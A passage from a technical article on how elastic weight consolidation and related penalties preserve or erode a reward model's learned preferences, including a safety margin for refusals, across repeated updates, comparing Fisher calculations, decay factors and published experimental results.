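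The more serious problem is where the springs pull. In the two-parameter example, the first round taught the reward model to prefer refusals of dangerous requests and ended at (1, 1), with a safety margin of 2. Suppose that every later batch pulls $\theta_1$ towards −1, as the second batch did, and does not involve $\theta_2$. Then $\theta_2$ stays at 1 and the safety margin is always $\theta_1 + 1$. Every batch has the same curvature for $\theta_1$, so with $\lambda = 1$ each update moves $\theta_1$ to the plain average of all the anchors and the new target:

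- Round 2: (1 − 1)/2 = 0
- Round 3: (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0
- Round 4: (1 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0

The safety margin drops to 1 in round 2 and stays there. By round 4, three batches have contained preferences for fewer refusals and only one for more, but $\theta_1$ is still halfway between the two targets and would still be there after a hundred rounds.

Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, explains this as double-counting. Round 2 ended at 0 because the first penalty was pulling towards 1, so half of that anchor's position comes from the first batch. Penalising distance from both 1 and 0 in round 3 therefore gives the first batch a weight of 1.5 and the second a weight of only 0.5. In round 4, the first, second and third batches have weights of 2, 2/3 and 1/3.

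This error favours whatever came first. That might suit a developer whose first batch was about safety, but the error would protect an obsolete style guide just as strongly. Huszár points out that giving later tasks a larger $\lambda$ can offset the bias, so researchers who tune $\lambda$ automatically may never notice it in their experiments.

### One anchor that moves

Huszár's alternative applies Laplace's approximation a second time. After round 2, the best available stand-in for the posterior given both batches combines the loss on batch 2 with the penalty for batch 1. Its peak is at $\theta^*_2$, because that is where training ended. Its curvature there is $F_1 + F_2$, because a quadratic penalty has the same curvature everywhere. Repeating the step after every round leaves a single penalty:

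$$\mathcal{L}_k(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \Big(\sum_{j<k} F_{j,i}\Big)\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{k-1,i})^2.$$

The anchor moves to the latest parameters and the Fisher values accumulate in a running sum, so storage stays at two numbers per parameter however many rounds there are.

In the example, the spring is anchored at 1 with one unit of stiffness in round 2, at 0 with two units in round 3, and at −1/3 with three units in round 4:

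- Round 2: (1 × 1 − 1)/2 = 0, for a margin of 1
- Round 3: (2 × 0 − 1)/3 = −1/3, for a margin of 0.67
- Round 4: (3 × (−1/3) − 1)/4 = −1/2, for a margin of 0.50

If the developer had kept only the first round's penalty and trained on batches 2, 3 and 4 together, $\theta_1$ would have ended at (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4, which is also −1/2. The running sum counts each batch exactly once. It still has the flaw of the diagonal approximation, since the full Fisher matrix would have kept the safety margin at 2 throughout.

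Some developers may want to keep a separate penalty for each round, for example so that they can replace one after revisiting its data. For this, Huszár derives corrected anchors, which remove the influence of earlier rounds from each stored position. For round 2 of the example, the corrected anchor is (2 × 0 − 1 × 1)/1 = −1, the second batch's own target. Separate penalties centered at 1 and −1 then give the right answer in round 3, (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3, but storage again grows with the number of rounds.

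### Drift from a moving anchor

Huszár's note contains no experiments. In *Progress & Compress*, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) adopted the single penalty but warned that its effect on nonlinear networks was unclear. They expected performance on older tasks to suffer, because no term holds the parameters close to the values learned for those tasks.

The moving anchor gives the right answer only if every round ends at the minimum of its penalised loss. Suppose round 2 overshoots, perhaps because the learning rate is too high, and leaves $\theta_1$ at −0.5 instead of 0. With separate anchors, the original spring at 1 still pulls the parameter back in round 3, to (1 − 0.5 − 1)/3 = −0.17. With a moving anchor, the penalty is centred on −0.5, as if that were the combined minimum for both earlier batches. Round 3 then ends at (2 × (−0.5) − 1)/3 = −0.67, and the safety margin is 0.33 when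 it should be 0.67. Each later penalty measures movement from a point that has already drifted, so it cannot correct the earlier error. A round that stops too early has the opposite effect, leaving the old margin too high.

Schwarz and colleagues looked for this weakness by training a small network on five scrambled-digit tasks, with 32 images per step, a high learning rate and deliberately untuned settings. After 500 or 1,000 steps per task, separate anchors gave higher accuracy on every task than online EWC, their version of the moving anchor. After 10,000 steps, separate anchors made it harder to retain the most recent tasks, while online EWC retained the older ones poorly, though better than training without a penalty. A single pass over 20,000 comparisons at 32 per step takes 625 steps, so reward model training may be closer to the shorter runs, where the moving anchor did worse.

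The Fisher values also go out of date, because they describe the curvature at the parameters where each round ended. Schwarz and colleagues note that the developer should ideally recompute all of them at every new anchor, but they consider this computationally infeasible. Recomputing them is impossible once the old comparisons are gone. In the example, the first batch's curvature was 0.105 at a margin of 2. At the margin of 1 where round 2 ends, the same pairs have a curvature of 0.197, because the model is less certain about them. A penalty with the updated value would leave a margin of 0.74 after round 3 instead of 0.67.

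In exact Bayesian updating, the number and order of steps would not matter. Henning, Cervera and colleagues (2021), in *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning*, observe that approximation errors are "recursively amplified" when each approximate posterior becomes the starting point for the next. The result then depends on the order of the tasks and on how similar they are. Two teams training reward models on the same comparisons could therefore end up with different safety margins because they collected the batches in a different order.

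### Letting old curvature fade

Online EWC keeps the moving anchor and multiplies the accumulated Fisher values by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 before adding the new ones:

$$\tilde F_k = \gamma\,\tilde F_{k-1} + F_k.$$

Schwarz and colleagues introduced the decay factor for agents that return to the same task several times. Without it, every visit would add another full set of penalties for that task. Huszár's corrected anchors would let the developer remove the old set first, but only if each task's penalties were stored separately and labeled by task. Decay avoids both requirements by weakening all the old penalties a little. Schwarz and colleagues also argue that a network of fixed size must forget something to make room for new learning, and that gradual, controlled forgetting is better than catastrophic forgetting. Decay can also help a model follow changing tastes.

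With $\gamma = 0.5$, the stiffness in the example is 1 in round 2, 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5 in round 3 and 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 1.75 in round 4:

- Round 2: (1 × 1 − 1)/2 = 0, for a margin of 1
- Round 3: (1.5 × 0 − 1)/2.5 = −0.40, for a margin of 0.60
- Round 4: (1.75 × (−0.40) − 1)/2.75 = −0.62, for a margin of 0.38

The table compares the three penalties. The storage column is for a billion parameters at two bytes per number.

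| Penalty | Storage before round 11 | Margin after round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 | Preference for the refusal after round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate anchors | 40 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Running sum | 4 GB | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 62% |
| Running sum with $\gamma = 0.5$ | 4 GB | 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 59% |

Published versions differ in how often they apply $\gamma$. Schwarz and colleagues multiply by it in the running sum and again in the penalty. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) applies it only in the sum, as here, on the grounds that the second factor discounts earlier rounds twice. With the second factor, the three margins in the example would be 0.67, 0.29 and 0.13. Because the extra factor is the same for all earlier rounds, it has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. Tuning $\lambda$ will compensate for it, but a team that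 copies $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ from a paper needs to know which version the paper used.

Even mild decay acts quickly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a batch retains 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of its original stiffness after ten more rounds. With 0.95 it retains 60%, and with 0.99, 90%. If a company collected most of its safety comparisons in the first round and updates the reward model every month, $\gamma = 0.9$ removes nearly two thirds of the protection for those comparisons within a year. Including some safety comparisons in every batch would renew that protection.

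The main test in *Progress & Compress* used 50 alphabets of handwritten characters, each as a separate task. The network had 217,000 parameters. Using separate anchors required storing 11.1 million numbers in total, compared with 446,000 for online EWC. The researchers tuned $\lambda$ for both methods and $\gamma$ for online EWC, settling on $\gamma = 0.95$. The table shows average accuracy over all the alphabets at the end of training.

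| Method | One pass through the alphabets | Five passes |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| Separate anchors | 67.3% | 76.0% |
| Online EWC | 70.0% | 79.2% |

The researchers also tracked accuracy on the first alphabet while the network learned the other 49, using the same $\lambda$ for both penalties and averaging over five different first alphabets. They found no significant difference in accuracy between online EWC and separate anchors.

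Schwarz and colleagues also normalise each task's Fisher values, so that every task counts equally regardless of the size of its gradients. A reward model team should be cautious about copying this step. In the Bayesian derivation, a batch's weight grows with its number of comparisons, while normalisation would give a batch of 2,000 the same weight as a batch of 20,000. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* also normalises, but to the first task's average rather than to 1. Normalising to 1 would have changed the effective strength of its penalty by several orders of magnitude.

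### When the penalty becomes too stiff

A sum of Fisher values never shrinks as rounds are added, because no term is negative. If a parameter has one unit of stiffness from each of ten earlier rounds, an eleventh round that also contributes one unit moves it 1/11, or 9%, of the way to its new target.

Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, analyse this decline in a case that they can solve exactly, following a derivation by Kirkpatrick and colleagues. A network with $M$ hidden units learns a sequence of random patterns, one per task, each with a yes-or-no label. Only the output weights change. Each pattern adds an average of $1/M$ to the Fisher value of every weight, so the stiffness after $t$ patterns is $t/M$. Solving for the best weights shows that the network absorbs a fraction

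$$\frac{1}{1+t/M}$$

of the information in the next pattern. With 100 hidden units, this is 91% after 10 patterns, 50% after 100 and 9% after 1,000. Once $t$ is much larger than $M$, the fraction falls in proportion to $1/t$, which is a power law. The two-parameter example follows the same formula with $M = 1$: the running sum moves $\theta_1$ by a half, a third and then a quarter of the remaining distance to −1.

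Part of this decline is justified, since full retraining would also give the newest batch only a tenth of the influence if ten batches disagreed about the same question. The decline is a fault when the new preference doesn't conflict with the old ones. In the example, they conflict only because of the diagonal approximation, but the penalty for moving $\theta_1$ still grows with every round.

Decay limits the problem because the total stiffness can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds' worth. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 10 rounds' worth, so the model always covers at least 9% of the distance. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the limit is 2 and the model covers at least a third. But a lower $\gamma$ also makes old protection fade faster, and no value of $\gamma$ avoids both problems.

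Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe the same effect at the level of single training steps. With learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $g$ of the new loss, a step on the penalised loss gives

$$\theta_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda F_i)\,\theta_i + \eta\lambda F_i\,\theta^*_i - \eta g_i.$$

The first two terms average the current value with the anchor, and over many steps this lowers the effective learning rate of important parameters. The running sum also has a practical limit. If each round adds 0.1 to $\eta\lambda F_i$, it reaches 2 after twenty rounds. Plain gradient descent then no longer converges, because each step overshoots the anchor by at least the parameter's previous distance from it. The developer would have to lower the learning rate for all parameters or cap the sum.

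How soon stiffness matters depends on the network's size and the tasks. Raghunathan and colleagues built a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, a size suited to about five scrambled-digit tasks, and trained it on 50. They used a moving average that keeps 90% of the old Fisher values, equivalent to $\gamma = 0.9$ with a smaller $\lambda$. Accuracy still fell as the number of parameters free to move shrank. Their method adds neurons when a layer is both fully used and heavily protected. The new weights have Fisher values of zero, so the penalty does not restrict them. The expanded network ended at about 48% average accuracy, higher than a fixed network that was a comparable size from the start. They tested only small, fully connected networks and expect larger ones to lose plasticity over longer sequences, so a reward model with billions of parameters may go through many updates before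 it stiffens.

Problems can appear much sooner when the tasks differ. Schwarz and colleagues trained agents on a series of Atari games and compared their score on the last game with that of a network trained on it alone. Agents with a separate penalty for each earlier game reached 50% to 55% of that score, and agents with online EWC reached 49% to 57%. Unprotected agents reached 98% to 125%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the accumulation of penalties. However, it was already present after one earlier game (55% and 53%) and was no worse after five (54% and 57%), so most of it seems to come from the first penalty rather than from accumulation. In a series of similar mazes, by contrast, training on the earlier mazes helped an agent with online EWC learn the last one faster, though it helped an unprotected agent more.

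Their remedy was to separate learning from retention. A second network learns each new task without any penalty. The protected network then learns to imitate its outputs, while online EWC limits forgetting of the earlier tasks. The second network reached 125% to 129% of the single-game score when the researchers reset it before each game. On the alphabets, the protected network's average accuracy after five passes was 82.8%, against 79.2% for online EWC alone. For reward models, one model could be trained without the penalty on the latest comparisons and its scores then distilled into the long-term model. But the stiff penalty would still apply during distillation.

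### Protecting the parameters that moved most

All these penalties need Fisher values, which take extra gradient computations after every round. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* replaces them with the distance each parameter moved during training, which takes almost no extra computation. In reinforcement learning, each update is a gradient of the log-likelihood multiplied by a measure of how good the response was. Parameters with large gradients therefore have large Fisher values and tend to move far. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected squared movement of parameter $i$ is proportional to $C_i F_i$, where $C_i$ depends on how consistently the rewards push the parameter in one direction. If $C_i$ is similar for most parameters, ranking them by movement gives roughly the same order as ranking them by Fisher information.

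The method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), works as follows:

1. After each task, it ranks the parameters in every weight matrix by how far they moved.
2. It adds those that moved most to a protected set, from which nothing is ever removed.
3. During the next task, it penalises the absolute distance of each protected parameter from its value at the end of the previous task. It divides the total by the size of the set.

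The method stores the previous parameters and one bit per parameter to mark the set, which takes about 2.1 gigabytes for a billion parameters. The division in the third step weakens the penalty on each parameter as the set grows. This counteracts the tendency of a running sum to make parameters harder to change with each round.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model for images and text with about four billion parameters, on medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts in turn. They compared CPO with several ordinary reinforcement learning methods, of which GSPO did best. Average accuracy on each task immediately after training on it was 69.7% with CPO and 70.1% with GSPO, so the model learned the tasks about equally well with either method. By the end of training, the average had fallen by 2.4 points to 67.3% with CPO, and by 14.1 points to 55.9%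 with GSPO.

Choosing the protected parameters at random lowered the final average to 56.2%, so movement was a useful criterion for choosing them. Keeping the parameters chosen by movement but squaring the distances, as EWC does, gave 57.4%. The researchers explain that a squared penalty permits small changes to many protected parameters, and these add up. Its force vanishes near the anchor, whereas an absolute penalty's force is constant and holds a parameter in place until the gradient from the new data exceeds it.

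The difference also affects drift. In the two-parameter example, an absolute penalty with a force of 0.105 lets $\theta_1$ move from 1 to 0 in round 2. At 0, the pull of the new data is also exactly 0.105, so when the anchor moves there for round 3, the same pull can't move the parameter any further. The safety margin is 1 after rounds 2, 3 and 4. A moving anchor need not cause cumulative drift if the penalty resists small movements, but a stronger pull in a later round would still move both the parameter and the anchor.

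CPO protects policies, and its link between parameter movement and Fisher information depends on how reinforcement learning computes updates. A reward model learns from annotators' labels instead, so ranking its parameters by movement might not identify the ones behind its old judgments. A team that still has a reward model's old comparisons could check this with little compute by calculating the Fisher values once and comparing their ranking with the ranking by movement.

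## Why firmly held judgments get little protection

A Fisher penalty protects confident judgments less than uncertain ones. The size of the difference depends on which of the several calculations called "the Fisher" the developer uses.

### Four ways to compute the Fisher information

The original EWC paper did not specify its calculation. According to *Three scenarios for continual learning*, it used the true Fisher information, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Other researchers have filled the gap in different ways, and van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared the common ones:

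- The exact version computes a squared gradient for every possible label of each old example and averages them using the model's predicted probabilities.
- The sampled version draws one label per example from those probabilities and squares its gradient.
- The empirical version squares the gradient for the label in the data.
- The batched version adds up the gradients of a whole minibatch, usually with the labels in the data, and squares the result.

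Van de Ven trained a network on small photographs split into five tasks of two classes each, and ran every version 30 times. The table shows each version's final accuracy at its best $\lambda$ and its total training time.

| Fisher calculation | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, on 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| Sampled | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 83.3% | 817 s |
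| Batched | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 s |

The standard errors of the five EWC results are about 0.7 points, so the exact version's lead of 1.6 points over the empirical one is suggestive but not large. On an easier digit benchmark, all versions reached about 99%, but the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. The batched version averages gradients before squaring them, so gradients that point in different directions cancel. If they cancel at random, a minibatch of 128 gives values about 128 times too small. A team that copies $\lambda$ from a paper that used a different calculation could therefore end up with almost no penalty. Van de Ven recommends the exact version, calculated on fewer examples if computing time is short.

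In a reward model, the exact version takes no more computation than the empirical one. With a hundred-class classifier, the exact version needs a hundred gradients per example. A comparison has only two possible labels, and the gradients for both are multiples of the same vector $g$, the gradient of the margin, so one gradient computation per pair is enough.

Sampling labels is a poor choice for confident pairs. At a margin of 5, the model gives the rejected response a probability of 0.67%, but the few sampled labels that favour it contribute 99% of the Fisher estimate. A sample of 128 such pairs has a 42% chance of containing none of these labels, and the estimate is then about 150 times too low.

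### Importance that vanishes with confidence

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identified a more basic problem with the empirical Fisher. In a classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's output is the predicted probability minus 1. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 60%, the squared gradient is 0.16, but at 99% it is 0.0001. EWC computes importance from squared gradients after training, when the model has become confident on many examples, so the parameters behind its most reliable predictions can receive almost no protection.

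Liu and Chang's remedy, logits reversal, changes only the importance calculation. A classifier turns its raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities. Logits reversal flips the sign of every logit before this step, so the class that the model was sure of looks almost impossible and the gradient for the correct label is close to its maximum. Liu and Chang call EWC with this change EWC-DR, for "Done Right".

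In one test, an image classifier learned 50 classes and then ten further tasks of five classes each, with no old images kept. Final accuracy over all 100 classes was 5.8% with EWC, 16.1% with online EWC and 58.9% with EWC-DR. When the classes were split into twenty equal tasks, the gain was smaller, from 5.3% with EWC to 17.2% with EWC-DR.

They also trained a model for images and text on four tasks in turn. In the second task, the model judges whether a statement about two photographs is true, so there are two possible answers, as in a comparison. Accuracy was 73% right after the model learned this task. After two more tasks, it had fallen to 52% with EWC, which is close to guessing, and to 67% with EWC-DR. Both versions learned the new tasks equally well.

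Part of the gap in the image classification tests may come from the baseline. Liu and Chang built those experiments on PyCIL, a library that, according to van de Ven, uses the batched calculation. Near the end of training, ordinary gradients tend to cancel within a minibatch, while reversed ones stay large. Liu and Chang also trained the classifier from scratch for 200 passes over the first classes, which makes a network very confident. Reward models usually train for only about one pass, so the problem could be milder for them.

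### From confidence to gradient scale

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traced the problem to something more general than classification. The derivation starts from what an update should preserve. If the aim is to keep the loss of each old example constant, a movement $\delta$ of the parameters changes that loss by about $g_\ell^{\top}\delta$, where $g_\ell$ is the gradient of the example's loss. Squaring this change and averaging over the examples gives

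$$\delta^{\top}\left(\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_n g_{\ell,n}\,g_{\ell,n}^{\top}\right)\delta,$$

and the matrix in the middle is the empirical Fisher. EWC with this matrix therefore penalises changes in the loss to first order. When a model fits an example well, small movements hardly change its loss, so the example has little weight even though larger movements could destroy the prediction.

Wiest's alternative, Improved EWC, measures how far the model's output moves away from the set of outputs that have the same loss. The formula therefore divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient at the output, which removes the effect of confidence and leaves the effect of the parameters on the output.

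For a reward model, each value of the Bradley-Terry loss corresponds to exactly one margin, so Improved EWC would penalise squared changes in the old margins, weighting every pair equally.

Wiest tested the method on ImageNet-R, a set of images in 200 classes, using a pretrained image model with a small adapter. The model learned ten tasks of 20 classes, with two passes over each. Wiest chose $\lambda$ on separate validation data, then compared the methods on ten class orders:

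| Method | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 28.1% |
| EWC, empirical Fisher | 64.2% |
| EWC, sampled Fisher | 64.8% |
| Improved EWC | 66.2% |
| Joint training | 82.0% |

Improved EWC scored 2.00 points higher than EWC, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 3.07. The comparison is careful, but the best $\lambda$ for both methods was the largest value that Wiest allowed, so stronger penalties might have changed the gap.

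On three language tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, Improved EWC scored 56.9% and EWC scored 57.0%. The model also scored 57.0% without any penalty, so EWC provided no benefit for a better weighting to increase. This test is closer to reward modeling than the image tests are, since reward modeling also involves fine-tuning a language model.

The results for logits reversal were mixed. In a separate study across several kinds of task, Wiest tuned each method on the same scores the study reports. EWC-DR scored 56.9% on ImageNet-R, compared with 59.8% for EWC. On an image segmentation benchmark, EWC-DR scored 30.8%, EWC 9.5% and Improved EWC 46.8%. Correcting the importance weights can bring a large gain or none, depending on the model and data.

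### The weights for pairs of responses

None of these papers applies its method to reward models. The weights in the table below come from substituting the Bradley-Terry loss into each formula and are untested in practice. Each pair contributes $w(m)\,gg^{\top}$ to the matrix, so the methods differ only in the factor $w$. The table assumes the annotator chose the response the model scores higher.

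| Calculation | $w(m)$ | Margin 0 | Margin 2 | Margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Fisher | $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.0066 |
| Empirical Fisher | $(1-\sigma(m))^2$ | 0.25 | 0.014 | 0.00004 |
| Logits reversal | $\sigma(m)^2$ | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Improved EWC, undamped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a reward model prefers refusing to give instructions for a poison by a margin of 5, which means a preference probability of 99.3%. That judgment gets about a fortieth of the weight of a tie with the exact Fisher, and less than a five-thousandth with the empirical Fisher. A larger $\lambda$ does not correct the imbalance, because it multiplies every weight equally. With the exact Fisher, raising $\lambda$ sixteenfold would give this judgment the weight that one with a margin of 2 had before, but the weight of the margin-2 judgment would also rise sixteenfold.

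In practice, Wiest damps Improved EWC by adding a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero. The constant is 1% of the denominator's median value over the old examples. If the median pair has a margin of 2, a pair at margin 5 gets a weight of 0.24 and a pair at margin 8 gets less than 0.001. The protection therefore still fades for the most confident pairs, although at much larger margins than with the empirical Fisher.

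The low Fisher weights are correct for deciding where to collect more labels. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives the same factor as the amount that one label reveals about the difference between two rewards, which is greatest near a 50–50 split. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses Fisher information to choose which comparisons to collect. Another label on the poison pair would teach the model almost nothing, so an annotator's time is better spent on other pairs. But losing that judgment could still do harm, even though it needs no further evidence.

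#### Mistakes and wrong labels

The empirical Fisher also protects errors. It gives a weight of 0.78 to a pair the model orders wrongly at margin −2, and 0.014 to a correctly ordered pair at margin 2. The resulting term penalizes changes in either direction, so it makes the error harder to correct. Logits reversal swaps the two weights.

If the model's probabilities match how often annotators choose each response, the empirical and exact Fisher agree on average, because the few labels that contradict the model have very large weights. At a margin of 2, these labels are 12% of the total and supply 88% of the empirical average. When a reward model has overfitted its training labels, fewer of them contradict it, so its empirical Fisher falls below the exact value.

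Labelling mistakes can therefore dominate the matrix. At a margin of 5, one label that contradicts the model weighs as much as 22,000 labels that agree with it. Wiest measured a similar effect in a small network with two classes. After 5% of the training labels were flipped, the mislabelled examples supplied 78% of the total importance in EWC's matrix, but 5% in Improved EWC's. On a benchmark of small photographs, flipping 25% of the labels reduced EWC's final accuracy from 56% to 28%, and Improved EWC's from 60% to 53%.

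In a reward model, a wrong label only flips the sign of the direction $g$, and the sign disappears in $gg^{\top}$. The penalty would still protect real judgments, but mainly on topics where annotators made mistakes or disagreed. It would give the least protection to safety comparisons that careful annotators labeled under clear guidelines.

#### Pairs that are far apart

A long $g$ can partly compensate for a low weight. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studied the gradients of reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons. Among pairs with nearly the same margin, the gradient was larger when the model's internal representations of the two responses were farther apart. For example, a refusal and a set of harmful instructions are far apart, while two pieces of code that differ by one logical error are close together.

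Safety pairs therefore tend to have a longer $g$, and the Fisher matrix scales with the square of that length. To offset the fall in weight from margin 2 to margin 5, $g$ would have to be about four times as long at margin 5 with the exact Fisher, and 18 times as long with the empirical Fisher. A developer can check whether $g$ is that much longer on a few hundred pairs.

Xie and colleagues propose dividing each pair's training loss by this distance, relative to a running average. In their tests, this raised accuracy on reasoning pairs by an average of about five points. A penalty computed from the rescaled loss would lose most of the compensation for safety pairs, so a team that trains this way should compute the Fisher information from the ordinary loss.

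### Does a large margin protect itself?

A reasonable objection is that a pair with a margin of 5 may need little stiffness, because the margin has to fall a long way before the model reverses its judgment, and the penalty grows with the square of the movement.

The Bradley-Terry loss makes it possible to check. Suppose an update moves the poison pair from a margin of 5 to −1. The loss at 5 is 0.007. At −1 it is 1.313, the value that *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) lists for a pair ordered wrongly by one point. The true loss therefore rises by 1.31. The quadratic approximation predicts

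$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.0066 \times 6^2 = 0.12,$$

about an eleventh of the true rise. Including the slope of the loss at 5 would add only 0.04. The table repeats the calculation for other starting margins, always ending at −1.

| Starting margin | Distance moved | Predicted rise in loss | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.12 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.014 | 1.31 |

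The objection holds only up to a margin of about 2. Beyond that, the curvature shrinks exponentially with the margin, which outweighs the growth in squared distance. Reversing the most confident judgment in the table therefore incurs the smallest penalty.

The curvature at the old parameters describes the loss accurately only for very small movements. The loss is almost flat at a margin of 5, but its curvature is 38 times as high at a margin of 0. EWC applies the low curvature at 5 to the whole movement. With the empirical Fisher, the predicted rise in loss is only 0.0008.

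The error can determine whether a judgment survives. One example is a model whose only parameter is the safety margin, with new data that pull it towards −1 with a stiffness of 0.105. With the exact Fisher and $\lambda = 1$, a margin that starts at 2 ends at 0.5, so the model still prefers the refusal. A margin that starts at 5 ends at −0.64, so the update reverses the stronger judgment. Training on the old pair's true loss along with the new data would have left the margin at about 1.2 in either case.

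Logits reversal and Improved EWC protect firmly held judgments too strongly. With the same $\lambda$, both leave the margin at about 4.4, so the model learns only a tenth of the new preference. They also penalise harmless changes. When the margin falls from 5 to 4, the predicted preference drops from 99.3% to 98.2% and the true loss rises by 0.011, but a weight of 1 gives a penalty of 0.5. If many confident pairs depend on the same parameters, the reward model could become hard to update after a few rounds.

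A weight of 0.073, between the exact Fisher's 0.0066 and logits reversal's 0.99, would give the correct penalty for a movement from 5 to −1 but would be too high for smaller movements. Since all these methods use the same $g$, a developer could try several weights without computing new gradients and choose the one that best preserves held-out old margins while still letting the model learn the new comparisons.

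Wiest points to a limitation that no choice of weights can remove. The penalty stores one average over all old examples, which can understate the importance of parameters that matter for only a few of them. If 500 of 20,000 comparisons concern dangerous requests, they make up 2.5% of the average, and their low weights reduce that share further. A separate matrix for the safety pairs, with its own $\lambda$, would address the dilution but would require storing one more number per parameter.

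### Computing importance before convergence

Another approach is to measure importance earlier in training, before the model becomes confident. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, Lim and See (2026) found that their Fisher values were close to zero after training converged, and the EWC penalty was only about a ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss. They instead computed the values at the tenth pass over the data, in training phases that stopped after 18 to 20 passes.

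This activated the penalty, but the results were still poor. Lim and See trained the model on three batches of batteries in turn, and its final error was 3.3 times that of joint training. Its error on the first batch rose from 0.004 to 0.005 after the second batch and to 0.013 after the third. They kept $\lambda$ at 0.4 throughout, so a much larger value might also have made the penalty active with the late Fisher values. The near-zero values came from their use of observed gradients. For a prediction task with squared error, the exact Fisher does not depend on the size of the errors, so calculating it instead could have solved the problem without a change in timing.

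Computing the values early would work similarly for a reward model. If the poison pair passes through a margin of 2 on its way to 5, its exact Fisher weight there is 0.105, sixteen times the final value. However, the developer needs extra gradient computations at an intermediate checkpoint and has no clear rule for choosing it. A reward model that trains for a single pass has no tenth pass to use. The early curvature also describes different parameters from those the penalty anchors. Changing the weights at the end of training avoids these difficulties.

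### Reusing the optimiser's statistics

Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, already keeps a running average of squared gradients for each parameter to set the size of its steps. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, tested whether developers could use this average in place of the Fisher diagonal. After each minibatch, Adam updates the average $v$ as

$$v \leftarrow \beta_2\,v + (1-\beta_2)\,\bar g^2,$$

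where $\bar g$ is the minibatch's average gradient and $\beta_2$ is usually 0.999. The formula squares an average, as in the batched Fisher, and includes gradients from earlier parameter values.

In the EWC experiments, computing the empirical Fisher took about 1,250 seconds, while loading and rescaling Adam's values took less than one second. The table shows final accuracy averaged over five runs.

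| Benchmark | Empirical Fisher | Adam's average, rescaled | Adam's average, not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in pairs | 99.6% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Scrambled digits | 94.6% | 94.5% | 92.1% |
| Photographs in ten tasks | 76.0% | 75.3% | 61.5% |

The main drawback is having to find the right scale for $\lambda$. Li and colleagues suggest multiplying the usual $\lambda$ by the number of examples that the Fisher calculation would have used, then searching around that value, though they have no formal justification for this rule. Developers have to tune $\lambda$ anyway, so this search adds little work. Lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.95, a common setting for language models, reduced accuracy on the photographs to 72.8%. In a separate test on merging models, the substitute also did worse if training had been too short.

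The slow decay of this average could be an advantage for reward models. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first step's squared gradient still counts 54% as much as the last one's after a single pass of 625 steps. The average therefore includes gradients from early in training, when most margins were near zero and confident judgments had not yet lost their weight. It would protect those judgments more than an empirical Fisher computed at the end, without any extra gradient computations. This too is a prediction from the formula, and Li and colleagues did not test reward models.

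The developer has to save Adam's running averages of squared gradients when training ends, which takes as much space as the Fisher values they replace. Published models rarely include these averages, so a team that starts from somebody else's reward model usually cannot use this method for the first update. From the second round on, the loss includes the EWC penalty as well as the new comparisons. Unless the developer applies the penalty outside Adam, its gradients also enter the averages, and parameters that the penalty already held strongly in place can appear more important than they are for the latest comparisons.

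## Training helpfulness after harmlessness, and the reverse

The closest tests of forgetting with real preference data train a language model on one set of comparisons, then on another, and measure how much it retains from the first. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* does this for four datasets, each in both orders. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model, so the relevance of its results to reward model updates depends on how DPO represents a preference.

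### The reward inside a DPO policy

Ordinary RLHF looks for the policy that earns the most reward, minus $\beta$ times a penalty for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As *COPR* sets out, the best policy for a reward $r$ has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels out of the margin. Any policy $\pi$ therefore has an implicit margin for each pair:

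$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right].$$

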